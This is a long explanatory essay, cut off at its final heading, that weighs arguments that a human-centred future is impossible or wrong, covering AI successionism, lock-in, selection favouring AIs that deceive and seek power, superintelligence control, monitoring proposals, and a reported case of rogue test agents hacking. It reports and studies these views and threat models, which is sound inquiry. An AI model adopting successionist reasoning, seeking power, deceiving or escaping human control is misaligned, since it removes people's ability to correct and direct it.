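# Must the far future stop being human-centred? The claims that a human-only future is impossible or immoral, and the replies

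## What is being claimed, and who claims it?

In a human-centred future, only humans matter, or only humans are in charge, or both, for as long as life lasts. Since the nineteenth century, a few scientists and writers have predicted that humanity will one day lose its place to something else, and some of them welcomed the prospect. In the 2020s, as companies worked to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine able to do most of the intellectual work that people do), more writers began to argue that humanity ought to give up its place. Their case contains two claims. The impossibility claim is that a human-centred future cannot last over the very long run. The immorality claim is that it would be wrong to aim at such a future, even if it could last.

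Daniel Faggella, who hosts The Trajectory, a podcast on the subject, makes both claims. He calls the human-centred future the "Eternal Hominid Kingdom". In it, humans, or creatures very like them, would stay in control for good and remain the only beings who mattered until the heat death of the universe, when energy has spread out so evenly that nothing can live or compute. Faggella dismisses this as a fantasy because he doubts that anyone could bring it about. He also thinks it a poor ambition, because human happiness and love look small to him beside what other minds might one day reach. He wants humans to build a "worthy successor". In this debate, a successor is a non-human being or civilisation that takes humanity's place, whether or not humans survive alongside it. He was already explaining the phrase in May 2024, in the Future of Life Institute interview *Dan Faggella on the Race to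 AGI* (2024).

The general name for the idea, successionism, comes from the AI researcher Andrew Critch. It reached the general press in 2026, when Vox published the journalist Sigal Samuel's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity*. The philosopher Émile Torres quotes Samuel's definition in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026). By that definition, AI successionists see AI as "our rightful heir". They think it wrong to restrain the machines, or even to align them with human values, and they would hand over the world even "if that means we go extinct".

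### Who counts, who decides, who lives

Samuel's definition covers three separate questions, and people who quarrel over successionism are often answering different ones.

Human-only value is the view that humans are the only moral patients, meaning the only beings whose good or harm matters for its own sake. Anyone who thinks that kicking a dog wrongs the dog rejects this view. The opposite extreme is impartiality, which means giving equal weight to equal interests, whoever has them.

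Human control means that humans make the decisions that shape the future, whether for their own benefit or for that of others. Human survival means only that humans, or beings who count as their descendants, continue to exist. Humans could survive for a billion years without control, under a machine government that looked after them. They could also keep control forever while giving every animal and every conscious machine its full moral weight. Human values could outlast humans if machines continued to act on them.

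Critics of successionism divide it along nearly the same lines. Control successionism is the view that human decisions and judgements should not steer the future. Its mild form is hard to object to, because human rulers have a mixed record and an incorruptible AI might make possible better public institutions than any human bureaucracy. Its strong form is the view that humans should stop choosing and judging on the large questions, perhaps even about their own lives, and that AI systems should do so instead, acting of their own accord. Experiential successionism is the view that a universe with only AIs, and no humans or other organic life, could still be good, and might be better than any human future.

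Control successionism is the denial that humans should keep control. Experiential successionism goes much further than denying that only humans have value, since a person can believe that dogs matter and still doubt that a universe full of software would have any value. It also makes human survival optional.

This distinction affects how many people count as successionists. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, described the AI world of San Francisco three weeks after moving there. She had overheard people say that it might be acceptable for all humans to disappear if something better replaced them, but she thought this view uncommon. She met "handoverism" far more often, in which humanity survives and entrusts its direction to AI. This is control successionism, held by people who want humans to live. One man who builds AI at a large company told her that he did not prefer this outcome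 but could see no other. Her main written example comes from the blogger Scott Alexander, who would let a godlike AI arrange the world as it saw fit once people had satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned. Her few weeks of conversation in one city show that the view exists, but not how many people hold it.

### The two arguments

Successionists seldom lay out their reasoning in steps. Put as an argument, the impossibility claim goes like this:

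1. A human-centred future must last as long as life does. One permanent departure from it, at any time, ends it.
2. Over spans that long, species, values and institutions change, and whatever spreads best crowds out the rest. No lock-in (a state that fixes values or institutions so firmly that they last for a very long time) will hold for ever.
3. Minds far more capable than human minds will come to exist, and the less capable cannot command the more capable indefinitely.
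4. So humans will at some point lose control, or cease to exist in any form that counts as human, or both.

The premise about change and the premise about capable minds are independent, and a defender of a human-centred future has to refute both. The second concerns control rather than survival, since humans could lose control to more capable minds without dying. Neither premise refutes the moral view that only humans matter, because a moral view does not become false when nobody remains to hold it. If that view is true, it stays true after the last human dies, and nothing that happens afterwards matters.

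The immorality claim has more steps, because it has to get from a thesis about who counts to a verdict on what to aim at:

1. Equal interests count equally, whatever the species or material of the being that has them.
2. Non-human beings could exist whose lives would hold far more good than human lives do, or goods that humans cannot have at all.
3. A human-centred future would keep such beings from existing, or would keep them down.
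4. It is wrong to aim at a much worse outcome when a much better one is available.
5. So it is wrong to aim at a human-centred future.

The opening premise is enough to rule out human-only value but not human control, because humans who accepted it could go on ruling as trustees for everyone. To conclude that humans should step down, the successionist must add that human rule would in practice shut out better lives, and to conclude that humans should disappear, the successionist must add that they use room or resources those lives require. The claim that a successor's life would hold more good depends partly on facts nobody has yet established, such as whether a machine successor would feel anything, since without feeling it would have no welfare to count. Many people also reject in ordinary life the principle that one must never aim at the worse outcome, for example when they put their own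 children ahead of strangers.

Faggella combines the two claims to avoid this last difficulty. He expects AGI, and told TechTarget, in *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*, that humanity would most likely be "attenuated" not long afterwards. "I don't think we'll have much control," he said, but people might still arrange "a nice way of bowing out". If human rule must end whatever anyone does, nobody can have a duty to preserve it, and the only choice left is which successor to build. Someone who loves humanity above everything else can accept that, and would still prefer a good successor to a bad one. The combined argument can therefore appeal to people who would never agree that humanity should make way for its betters.

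The argument depends heavily on timing, though. The fact that human control will end eventually is no reason to give it up now. If humans could keep control for another ten million years, a human future would still be an option for that time and would have to be compared with its rivals. Ruling it out requires a forecast that humans will lose control soon, not just a premise that they will lose it sometime before the heat death. Faggella's remark also contains a tension, because the less control people have over the transition, the less they can choose what comes out of it. His advice makes sense if humans, like parents, have enough influence now to shape their successors but will have too little later to restrain them. That position is coherent but narrow, and someone who merely thinks that nothing lasts has no particular reason to hold it.

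### An old prediction with several morals

In 1863 the English novelist Samuel Butler wrote a letter, "Darwin among the Machines", to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. He argued that machines were evolving faster than animals and that people were creating their own successors. People would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He concluded, perhaps not seriously, that people should destroy every machine immediately. In *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929), the physicist J. D. Bernal expected part of humanity to rebuild its bodies and leave for space. The rest would keep the Earth, which might become a "human zoo" so well run that its inhabitants never noticed they were in one. Bernal was describing human survival without control nearly a century before Teslo's handoverists.

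By the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec saw no reason to regret that AIs would take over from humans. In a passage that Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes, he wrote that human genes "have finally outsmarted themselves" by producing these AIs, and that people should welcome the life of these "children of our minds". Richard Sutton, a leading researcher in reinforcement learning (the training of machines by reward), likewise calls the succession inevitable and advises against resisting it.

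Writers in the 2020s have added a metaphor from computing, the bootloader, which is the small program that starts a computer and then passes control to the operating system. In an essay that Teslo discusses, Ginevra Lily Davis calls humans "an intermediary step" of this kind. On 5 October 2026 Elon Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Torres (2026) collected the reactions in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus concluded that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines, and Dean Ball of OpenAI understood him to mean that humanity was building a successor species. Musk did not quite say this, since a bootloader stays on the disk after the machine has started, although it has nothing more to do until the next restart. According to Teslo, Musk first took an interest in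 AI to fight the successionism of Larry Page, the Google co-founder who had called him a speciesist.

In the mildest versions of the claim, the word "successor" has broadened so much that it need not mean a new kind of being. When the philosopher Joe Carlsmith appeared on The Trajectory, the episode's title described the successor as a wiser civilisation that uses AI, which would not require humans to step aside.

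In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit offers an explanation of why the stronger versions appeal to some people who build AI. In his account, the dangers of their work conflict painfully with their picture of themselves, and increasingly so as AGI comes nearer. They therefore look for a story in which they are heroes, history is on their side and the future will be good. Successionism is one such story, though Kulveit thinks it a less common choice than "it's better if the good guys develop AGI". His explanation of how the belief spreads gives a reason to distrust the enthusiasm of those inside the industry, but no reason to think any of the belief's premises are false.

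### Replacing humans or changing them

Moravec's children of the mind are machines that people build, while Bernal's space-dwellers are people who have rebuilt themselves. Transhumanism belongs with Bernal's view, because it holds that humans should use technology to change themselves, so that the beings of the future are altered humans. Samuel's definition excludes transhumanism, and Torres objects to the word "successionism" for that reason.

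According to Torres, AI successionists want to build new minds from scratch, which would displace humans as an invasive species displaces an island's native species. Most of Silicon Valley's futurists dislike that idea and hope to become posthumans themselves by lengthening their lives, enhancing their intelligence and uploading their minds to computers. Torres thinks the present species would end either way. The programme is to create or become a posthuman species and then let it replace humanity. Some people accept the first step but reject the second, a position Torres calls the "coexistence view" and finds implausible. Torres argues that unaltered humans would have no economic or scientific use to posthumans but would still consume finite resources, so no one would have a reason to keep them.

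This is a sound point about vocabulary, because a reader who knows only the word "successionist" would not guess how many people who reject the label also expect *Homo sapiens* to give way. The accompanying accusation that such people are "pro-extinctionist" has weaker support. One of Torres's examples is Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who has written that digital copies of human minds might someday help humanity transcend its physical limits. Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never say in public that the biological species should die out. The accusation rests on a forecast of what enhancement would lead to, and people can misjudge where their plans lead without wanting the result.

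Some cases are harder to classify. Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, recounts an interview in which the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat asked the investor Peter Thiel whether he would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel hesitated for so long that Douthat remarked on it, then answered yes. Immediately afterwards, he called for a transformation of a person's heart, mind and entire body. His two answers are consistent only if a being changed that much is still a member of the human race. Much of the disagreement about human survival is about whether such beings count as human, since "descendant" can mean a great-grandchild or an uploaded mind.

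Critics of transhumanism often pair it with antihumanism, the view that the world would be better without people. Philosophy Now's *After The Humans Are Gone* gives the antihumanist reasoning: humans cause extinctions on the scale of an asteroid, so one can argue that they ought to extinguish themselves. This argument rests on the harm humans do and doesn't require a successor to humanity. The American Scholar's *The End Is Only the Beginning* says both camps expect *Homo sapiens* to vanish, the transhumanists "by climbing instead of falling". It quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who thinks reaching humanity's full potential would probably mean becoming "something beyond the humanity of today".

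The Belgrade astronomer Milan Ćirković (2026), in *The penalty of Adams*, calls this symmetry false. He is answering the science journalist Adam Becker and the critic Adam Kirsch, whose book *The Revolt Against Humanity* (2023) treats the two movements as twin threats. His main argument, drawn from biology, is that new forms of life do not require the extinction of old ones. Microbes that use oxygen did not wipe out those that live without it. Bacteria found more niches after complex cells evolved, and birds prospered alongside mammals. He adds, without giving figures, that most living transhumanists regard the disappearance of unaltered humans as neither necessary nor desirable. He also argues that even a world without human bodies could keep human values, whereas extinction would end all further choice.

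The biology supports his argument less than he thinks. Bacteria have done very well, but they govern nothing, so the comparison suggests that humans could survive, not that they would stay in control. His examples also involve creatures that mostly live in different ways. Similar creatures that wanted the same things have fared worse. Several human species once shared the Earth, and only one remains. Torres's worry is about this kind of case, where beings would want the same resources.

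Ćirković, who wishes humanity well, has a second argument that amounts to a version of the impossibility claim. Kirsch's alternative, "mere humanism", would keep people roughly as they are. Ćirković asks what would happen if everyone adopted it tomorrow: whether they would have to ban advanced AI research and the settlement of space, whether biological and cultural evolution would stop, and how a liberal society of unimproved humans would deal with a fanatic who had weapons of mass destruction. He concludes that mere humanism is unstable and must collapse into transhumanism or antihumanism. This conclusion depends partly on his broad definition of transhumanism, which covers any thought or action that assumes the human condition is not fixed and that rational problem-solving can improve it. Vaccination and decent schooling both fit that definition, so a humanist who favours them counts as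 a transhumanist even without supporting mind uploading.

### Who wants a human-only future for ever?

Hardly anyone defends the Eternal Hominid Kingdom as Faggella describes it. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel comes closest, in The Intrinsic Perspective's *How to prevent the coming inhuman future*. He regards humanness as "an innately moral quality" that matters in addition to happiness or pleasure. His example is *Brave New World*, whose citizens are drugged and content but whose society is still a dystopia, because it denies them human relationships and human ways of living. Hoel does not hold that only humans count, however. He says that the suffering of a primate moves people more than that of an octopus, and rightly, because the primate lives more as people do. On that view, other species have more moral weight the more they resemble humans.

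Other opponents of succession accept that humanity need not stay as it is. The essay *Why I am not a successionist* accepts that descendants may come to differ from present humans as much as humans differ from chimpanzees, provided that the change happens through a chain of lives each worth valuing. It would perhaps also accept the same process in a very fast and faithful computer simulation. It objects to a break in that chain, but sets no limit on how different the eventual descendants may be.

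David Shapiro, a former successionist, argues against replacement in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (2026). He still thinks that machines will surpass humans on every measure that matters, but he says this does not mean they must take over the cosmos. He argues that people want to go on living and will not pay for their own removal, and that they might use superintelligence to perfect the human form instead of leaving it behind. He considers whether people could lose control gradually, through a series of small compromises, and replies only that he is not convinced. He rejects human-only value outright because he thinks that people already believe in the intrinsic value of all life.

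The practical policy closest to a human-only future is a permanent ban on AI more capable than humans. In an open letter that Torres quotes, Scott Alexander objects that such a ban would condemn people to "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". His objection to a human-centred future is moral, but even someone who cares only about humans could accept it, because it concerns the harm to humans of missing what they might have become.

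So opponents of succession hold a more modest position than the one Faggella attacks. They want humans and their descendants to go on existing with no end date and to keep control for the foreseeable future, and most of them give some moral weight to animals. Proving that no arrangement lasts until the heat death of the universe would not refute this position, because its holders never promised that one would. A successionist can reply that if every generation declines to hand over control because it is too early, human control continues indefinitely, and its defenders should say under what conditions they would let it end.

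## Can any species or set of values last until the heat death?

A human-centred future has to last as long as life does, which could be a very long time. The strength of the argument from change depends on how long life could last.

Fossils suggest that a typical mammal species lasts about a million years. *Homo sapiens* has existed for roughly 300,000. The Earth should stay habitable for much longer, for hundreds of millions of years according to the philosopher William MacAskill in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). The Sun is slowly brightening and will eventually make the planet too hot for life. A civilisation that never left the Earth would end then, but one that had settled other stars could go on.

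In *A Dying Universe*, Adams and Laughlin calculated how long other stars will last. The smallest burn for around ten trillion years, and roughly four-fifths of all the stars that have ever formed have hardly begun to age. After about 10¹⁴ years (a hundred trillion), galaxies run out of gas for new stars. If that period were compressed into a year, a typical mammal species would last a third of a second. Black holes go on giving off energy until about 10¹⁰⁰ years (a one followed by a hundred zeros), and the heat death comes only after that. Adams and Laughlin warn that their timetable becomes less certain the further it runs. They also left open whether heat death would come at all if the expansion of the universe were speeding up. In 1998, the year after their review appeared, other astronomers found that the expansion is speeding up.

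### Drift, distance and selection

Biological evolution is the most familiar reason to doubt that anything human could last until the heat death, but it is probably the least urgent. The philosopher Nick Bostrom told Thought Economics that it is at present "not the main engine of change in the human condition". Society and technology change faster, and people are learning to alter human nature directly, for instance through gene therapy and drugs that sharpen the mind. By redesigning themselves, humans may become a different species in less than a million years.

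Cultures also change quickly. English speakers today cannot read *Beowulf* without training, although it is only about a thousand years old. Each generation learns its language and morals imperfectly and adds its own ideas, so cultures change even when nothing pushes them in a particular direction. Rulers have never prevented this for long. As MacAskill points out, they die, they cannot fix the next generation's values, and they cannot set up institutions that will reliably carry out their wishes.

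Distance would make the divergence worse. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light-years across, so a government on one side would wait about 200,000 years for a reply from a colony on the other. Colonies could all remain human even if they came to share nothing else, so divergence alone would not end the human-centred future. But the more independent colonies there are, the more likely it is that one of them hands itself over to machines or redesigns its people beyond recognition, and the others would hear of it too late to interfere.

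Selection is a stronger force than drift because it keeps pushing the same way. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, takes the conditions for it from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. None of this requires genes. Hendrycks also relies on an equation by the geneticist George Price, which in its usual form reads:

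Δz̄ = [Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)] / w̄

Here z is a trait, such as an AI system's willingness to deceive, w is the number of copies that an individual leaves, and a bar marks an average. The covariance, Cov(w, z), measures selection. If individuals with more of the trait leave more copies, the average rises. E(w Δz) measures how far copies differ from their originals. Keeping a population's values fixed therefore requires copying them accurately and preventing rival values from spreading faster.

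Even a small reproductive advantage can make a rare trait common. Suppose one being in a billion has a trait that makes its kind multiply 1% faster per generation than everyone else. After about 2,100 generations, its kind will make up half the population. With human generations of 25 years, that takes some 52,000 years. Machines that replaced themselves daily would take under six years. Hendrycks stresses that the number of generations matters, not the number of years. He expects competition between companies and between armies to favour AI systems that deceive people and seek power, because an agent with fewer scruples has more options.

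Bostrom had described a similar danger in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He imagined a world of minds that can copy themselves, in which leisure and play disappear, and perhaps consciousness too, because they use resources without helping a mind to multiply. He thought a globally coordinated policy might be the only remedy. Hendrycks likewise concedes that "unprecedented global and economic coordination" could stop the competition and defeat selection. Both arguments predict what will happen if nobody intervenes, so the dispute is about whether anyone could prevent that outcome for long enough.

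### How fast would the risk have to fall?

Let h(t) be the chance per year, at time t, that the world permanently leaves the human-centred state. The chance of still being in that state at time T is:

S(T) = exp(−∫₀ᵀ h(t) dt)

The chance of lasting through a period falls exponentially with the sum of the yearly risks over that period. A constant risk of one in a million a year, roughly what a typical mammal species has faced, gives a 37% chance of lasting a million years. Over a billion years, the yearly risks sum to a thousand, and the chance of lasting is about 10⁻⁴³⁴. A smaller constant risk delays this decline but doesn't prevent it.

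If the annual risk starts at one in a million and halves smoothly every million years, the sum of the annual risks never exceeds 1.44, so the chance of lasting for ever is about 24%. Nearly all the risk falls in the first ten million years.

A falling risk is not always enough, however. If the risk fell to a half of its starting value after a million years, a third after two million, a quarter after three million and so on, it would approach zero, but the total risk over time would still grow without limit.

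| Yearly risk, starting at one in a million | Chance of lasting a million years | Chance of lasting a billion years | Chance of lasting for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 37% | about 10⁻⁴³⁴ | 0 |
| Falls in inverse proportion to time | 50% | 0.1% | 0 |
| Halves every million years | 49% | 24% | 24% |

The impossibility claim therefore depends on the premise that no arrangement could make the risk fall fast enough. People who make the claim seldom argue for this premise. They point out that everything has changed so far, but that is evidence about the risk when nobody had the means to reduce it. The claim also requires great confidence. Someone who gives a 90% chance to the constant risk and only 10% to the halving risk must still accept a 2.4% chance that the human-centred state lasts for ever, which makes that outcome unlikely but not impossible.

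However, h(t) covers every way of leaving the state, so the risks of extinction, of losing control and of abandoning the old values add together, and a defender has to reduce all of them. Disasters that would kill everything are the exception, because a human-centred future that ended along with life would have lasted as long as life did. Adams and Laughlin mention one such possibility, that empty space is unstable and will some day collapse into a state with different laws of physics.

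If humans died out but most other mammals survived, MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another species would build a civilisation in the time the Earth has left. If none did, he thinks there is about a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe.

Spreading to many colonies makes humans more likely to survive somewhere but less likely to stay in charge everywhere. If ten colonies each have a 24% chance of staying human-centred for ever, and what happens in one has no effect on the rest, the chance that at least one succeeds is 93%, while the chance that all ten succeed is about one in two million. Humans could be fairly confident of staying in charge everywhere only if some authority bound the colonies together.

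### How values could be made to last

The main argument that the risk could fall fast enough comes from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. MacAskill restates it in his essay for Forethought, where he denies that constant change in the past proves that change will continue. He compares history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always comes to rest.

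Suppose one power comes to dominate the world and wants to preserve a constitution, perhaps one that reserves all major decisions to humans. It would first train an AGI to understand the constitution and have the goal of enforcing it. It would then let this AGI run the country, or make every military and police machine obey the constitution and stop anyone from building machines that don't. The power would store copies of the AGI in many places. When working copies had learned so much that their goals might have shifted, it would reload the original to check them. MacAskill compares this with calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the American constitution means.

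Storage is the most convincing part of the scheme. Suppose that each copy has a 1% chance of failing in any year and that caretakers replace the failures. The probability that ten copies would all fail in the same year is 10⁻²⁰. For sixty copies it is 10⁻¹²⁰, small enough that at least one would almost certainly survive at any time until the heat death. Copies also help with distance, since a colony ship could carry the constitution and its enforcer instead of consulting a capital. But this arithmetic assumes that the copies fail independently. They would all share any flaw in the original, and a clever enemy might destroy them all at once.

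MacAskill also argues that a civilisation could survive enemies and surprises. One that had discovered nearly everything would face no more upheavals from new inventions. A world government would have no foreign rivals, and rulers could design citizens who approved of them. Even without a world government, star systems might be so much easier to defend than to attack that their owners could keep them indefinitely. MacAskill admits that defenders' past advantages, such as those from castles and trenches, were temporary.

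The power that holds everything together could be a league of AI systems rather than a state. Hendrycks proposes an "AI Leviathan", whose members would band together, with human help, against any system that tried to seize power. It would be useless if one system became stronger than all the others combined, and catastrophic if the members colluded against humans. He adds that selection would work against any arrangement that kept humans involved when the machines could do better without them.

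A government could build a permanent order in stages. MacAskill describes a "lock-in escape velocity", at which a government uses ten secure years to obtain twenty more, then uses those twenty to obtain forty, and so on. At that pace, 27 terms cover a billion years and 329 terms reach 10¹⁰⁰ years, the date assumed here for the heat death. A government with a 99% chance of surviving each term would have a 76% chance of lasting a billion years and about a 4% chance of lasting until the heat death. At 99.9% per term, its chance of reaching the heat death would be 72%. Because the yearly risk falls only in inverse proportion to time, the government would be certain to fall eventually if time were infinite, but it could still last until the heat death.

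The doubling is an assumption, and history offers little support for it. MacAskill's nearest example is the liberal values in the American constitution, which have survived in modified form for 250 years. Holden Karnofsky had argued that this century could be the most important in history because AI might produce societies that stay stable for billions of years. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, he listed this idea among the weakest points of his case and called his main treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". MacAskill doesn't claim certainty either. He expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how good the future might be.

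Some rivals might also be impossible to bargain with. Joe Carlsmith imagines "locusts", agents that want only to grow and to consume resources as fast as possible. They would gain nothing from a truce, unlike ordinary competitors, who want resources for some further purpose and would waste them in a race. If locusts reached each new galaxy slightly sooner by burning up the last one, anyone who stopped to use a galaxy for something else would fall behind. Unless defence is much easier than attack, the only protection is to stop such agents from arising or growing powerful anywhere, for as long as there is anything left to consume.

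Together, these arguments make a very long lock-in plausible but far from certain. They are enough to rebut the unsupported claim that nothing can last. But they don't show that humans would benefit, because a government of machines could use the same methods to keep humans from ever regaining control.

### The moral price

Using lock-in to answer the impossibility claim makes a defender of a human-only future more vulnerable to the immorality claim. MacAskill asks readers to imagine that Stalin could have uploaded his mind in the 1950s and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. People who seize that much power are more likely than others to be sadists or psychopaths, and nobody could force them to listen to opposing views. They might not need a secret police if they had designed a population that would never rebel.

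A kinder regime could still stop moral progress. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better ideas replace them. If moral progress happens in the same way, immortal rulers would halt it, as would parents who designed their children to agree with them. Slavery had respectable defenders for most of recorded history, and a lock-in at almost any time before 1800 might have preserved it. A lock-in today would preserve present attitudes to animals and machines, whether or not they are right.

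The measures needed against locusts are also alarming, because a power strong enough to stop every dangerous agent from growing could stop every harmless experiment too. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably require restraining competition a good deal, but he compares the policy to Cronus, who ate his children because a prophecy warned that they would overthrow him.

A narrower lock-in would fix only the rule that humans decide and leave them free to change everything else, including their morality. MacAskill allows for this, since the values people preserve could include a method for revising them. Enforcers would still have to watch everyone who might build a rival mind, and the rule would have to specify who counts as human. MacAskill also warns that a minimal set of shared norms could lead to a more thorough lock-in over time.

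### Which descendants count as human?

In the strictest sense, a human is a member of the present species, with a body and mind much like those of people today. If only such beings count, the impossibility claim is almost trivially true. No mammal species has lasted close to a billion years, and physics may rule out lasting until the heat death. Many theories predict that protons, which are part of every atom, eventually decay. On the timetable that Adams and Laughlin think most plausible, planets would disintegrate after about 10³⁸ years, and human bodies could not outlast them. No experiment has yet observed proton decay, but hardly anyone's hopes for humanity depend on whether it happens.

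Preserving the species in this sense would also mean forbidding people to change themselves. In *Transhumanist values*, Bostrom (2005) asks what people should do if improving the human condition requires changing the condition of being human. The transhumanist answer is to make the change. A defender of a human-centred future can agree, provided the altered people still count as human.

If altered descendants count, much of the argument from change no longer applies. Evolution, cultural drift and deliberate redesign become part of human history rather than ways it could end. The risk h(t) then covers only extinction, loss of control and displacement by beings who are not descendants. The fossil figure of a million years is a poor guide to that smaller risk, because it includes both species that died out and species that changed so much that palaeontologists gave their later members a new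 name. The ancestors of *Homo sapiens* disappeared in the second way, and few people would call that a catastrophe for them.

It is hard to decide how broadly to define "descendant". *Why I am not a successionist* asks only for an unbroken chain of worthwhile lives, and Moravec counted machines as children too. If a machine counts as a descendant because humans built it and trained it on human writing, then giving the universe to machines would not end the human-centred future. Even Faggella could endorse a human-centred future in that sense, so a definition this broad would remove the disagreement.

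The definition of "human" matters most if only humans have moral value. A person whose brain was so heavily altered that they no longer counted as human would then lose all moral standing, whereas under human control they would lose the vote.

The impossibility claim gets much of its apparent force from using "human" in a strict sense in its premises and a looser one in its conclusion. *Homo sapiens* will very probably not last, but that does not settle whether people's descendants, in some recognisable sense, will still exist and govern themselves.

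### Why "not for ever" does not mean "not now"

Even if the impossibility claim is true and human control must eventually end, that is no reason to end it now, just as the certainty of death is no reason to die now. If human control had a constant one-in-a-million risk of ending each year, it would be certain to end eventually, but it would have a 99.99% chance of lasting another century. On average it would last another million years, more than three times as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed. A successionist who wants to give advice for the present must therefore also forecast the near future or show that the losses from waiting would be too great.

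Successionists have good grounds to try to prevent lock-in before it happens. MacAskill thinks it fairly likely that lock-in will become possible this century, and a human government could then use it to rule out any successor permanently. Preventing this would leave later generations free to decide whether to have a successor, and it does not require anyone to hand over control.

The argument from change would also apply to the successor. Its members would vary, copy themselves imperfectly and compete, and its colonies would be just as many light-years apart. If it could not keep its values fixed, something would displace it in turn, possibly something like Carlsmith's locusts. If it could, permanence is possible, and humans with the same technology could try for it too. To show that a successor could last where humans could not, a successionist has to point to a relevant difference. The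 most obvious one is that humans would be trying to keep control over minds far more capable than their own.

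## Can humans stay in charge of minds more capable than their own?

Richard Sutton thinks not, and his argument has four steps. He set them out in September 2025 for the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel:

1. No government or organisation dominates the world, and people do not agree on how to run it.
2. Researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level but will reach superintelligence, meaning minds far more capable than any human's.
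4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around will gain resources and power.

Sutton said all four seemed "clear and sure to happen", and concluded that power will pass either to AI or to "AI-enabled, augmented humans". But if augmented people still count as human, he could be right at every step and humans could still remain in charge. The claim that a human-only future is impossible also requires that people with enhanced brains lose out to machines with no human part. That may well be true, since a machine without a brain attached can run faster and copy itself freely, but Sutton did not argue for it.

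Sutton's argument does not need the step about understanding intelligence, because companies have built very capable systems without it. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*, reports that Dario Amodei admitted researchers understand only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside their models. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2026) remarks that AI went from chatbots in 2024 to proving the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. Capability without understanding makes Sutton's forecast more likely, but it also removes one of the reassurances he gave Patel, that people would understand the minds they designed and could therefore change them.

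By the end of 2026 there was little technical reason to doubt that AI would go beyond the human level. Anthropic said its model Claude had written over 90% of the company's code in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026). People could still decide not to go that far. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want to "place limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". But a limit that one company observes and others ignore would not keep people in control for long. The argument therefore depends on whether intelligence brings power, and whether anyone can coordinate to prevent it.

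### Does intelligence bring power?

Intelligence and power are only loosely linked among humans. The cleverest people seldom govern, and the physicists who built the atomic bomb did not decide where to drop it. But humans differ from one another in intelligence far less than they differ from other animals. Chimpanzees are stronger than people, yet their survival now depends on what people choose to do with forests. If machines come to exceed humans by as much as humans exceed chimpanzees, the comparison between species is the better guide, and it supports Sutton's view.

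The comparison with chimpanzees has a large flaw, because chimpanzees did not build humans or choose what humans would want, whereas engineers can try to shape what a machine wants. A baby cannot command its parents, but they get up at night to look after it because they care about it. Greater intelligence gives a being the means to take power, but whether it does so depends on its goals and on who can stop it.

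Patel suggested to Sutton that people should raise AI much as they raise children, by instilling enough honesty and integrity to refuse harmful requests but not planning careers for them. Sutton asked whether there were any universal values to teach. Patel doubted it, but said that this does not stop parents from giving their children a good education. His comparison supports the idea that humans can influence their successors more than the idea that they can control them, because even well-raised children stop taking orders from their parents when they grow up.

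To stay in charge, humans therefore need machines that keep serving them and a way to tell whether the machines are doing so. People often rely on experts who know more than they do. A patient can't judge a surgeon's technique, but other surgeons can, and so can a court if the operation goes wrong. No human would be able to check a superintelligent system's work in this way.

For some tasks, checking is much easier than doing. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis ran to 17 million lines, but it was written in Lean, a language whose steps a computer can check, and Lean's community certified it within a day. No such checker exists for a national budget or a peace treaty. The effects of either may take decades to appear, and people will still disagree about whether they were good.

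METR, an organisation that assesses the risks of advanced AI, has reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models of July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing goals that their makers did not intend. The best guess of Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was light and based only on Anthropic's internal report.

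Humans were still in charge in the summer of 2026, but largely because the machines were weaker in the respects that mattered. That reason will disappear if capability keeps rising. METR's finding shows only that nobody has yet demonstrated that control over stronger systems will work, not that it must fail. Small failures already happen. Hundreds of OpenAI's test agents went rogue in July and turned to hacking, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026).

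The problem becomes harder when AI systems build their own successors. Suppose each generation has a 99% chance of passing on its makers' intentions intact, and nobody notices the failures. After *n* generations, the chance that the original intentions survive is 0.99ⁿ, which falls to a half after 69 generations. At 99.9% per generation, it takes about 690. Human checks between generations would help only if people had time to do them and caught the errors. Amodei gives a similar reason for keeping humans involved. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports his view that capabilities could otherwise advance faster than people can control or adapt to them.

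The computer scientist Boaz Barak proposes using AI to monitor other AI and keeping the trustworthy systems ahead of the rest, so that untrustworthy ones stay too weak to endanger the world. If this worked, it would matter less that humans were less capable than any single machine, because the strongest machines would be ones they could trust. But the proposal needs a cap on the rate of progress, and according to *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Barak does not know a good way to set or enforce one.

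### Losing control without a takeover

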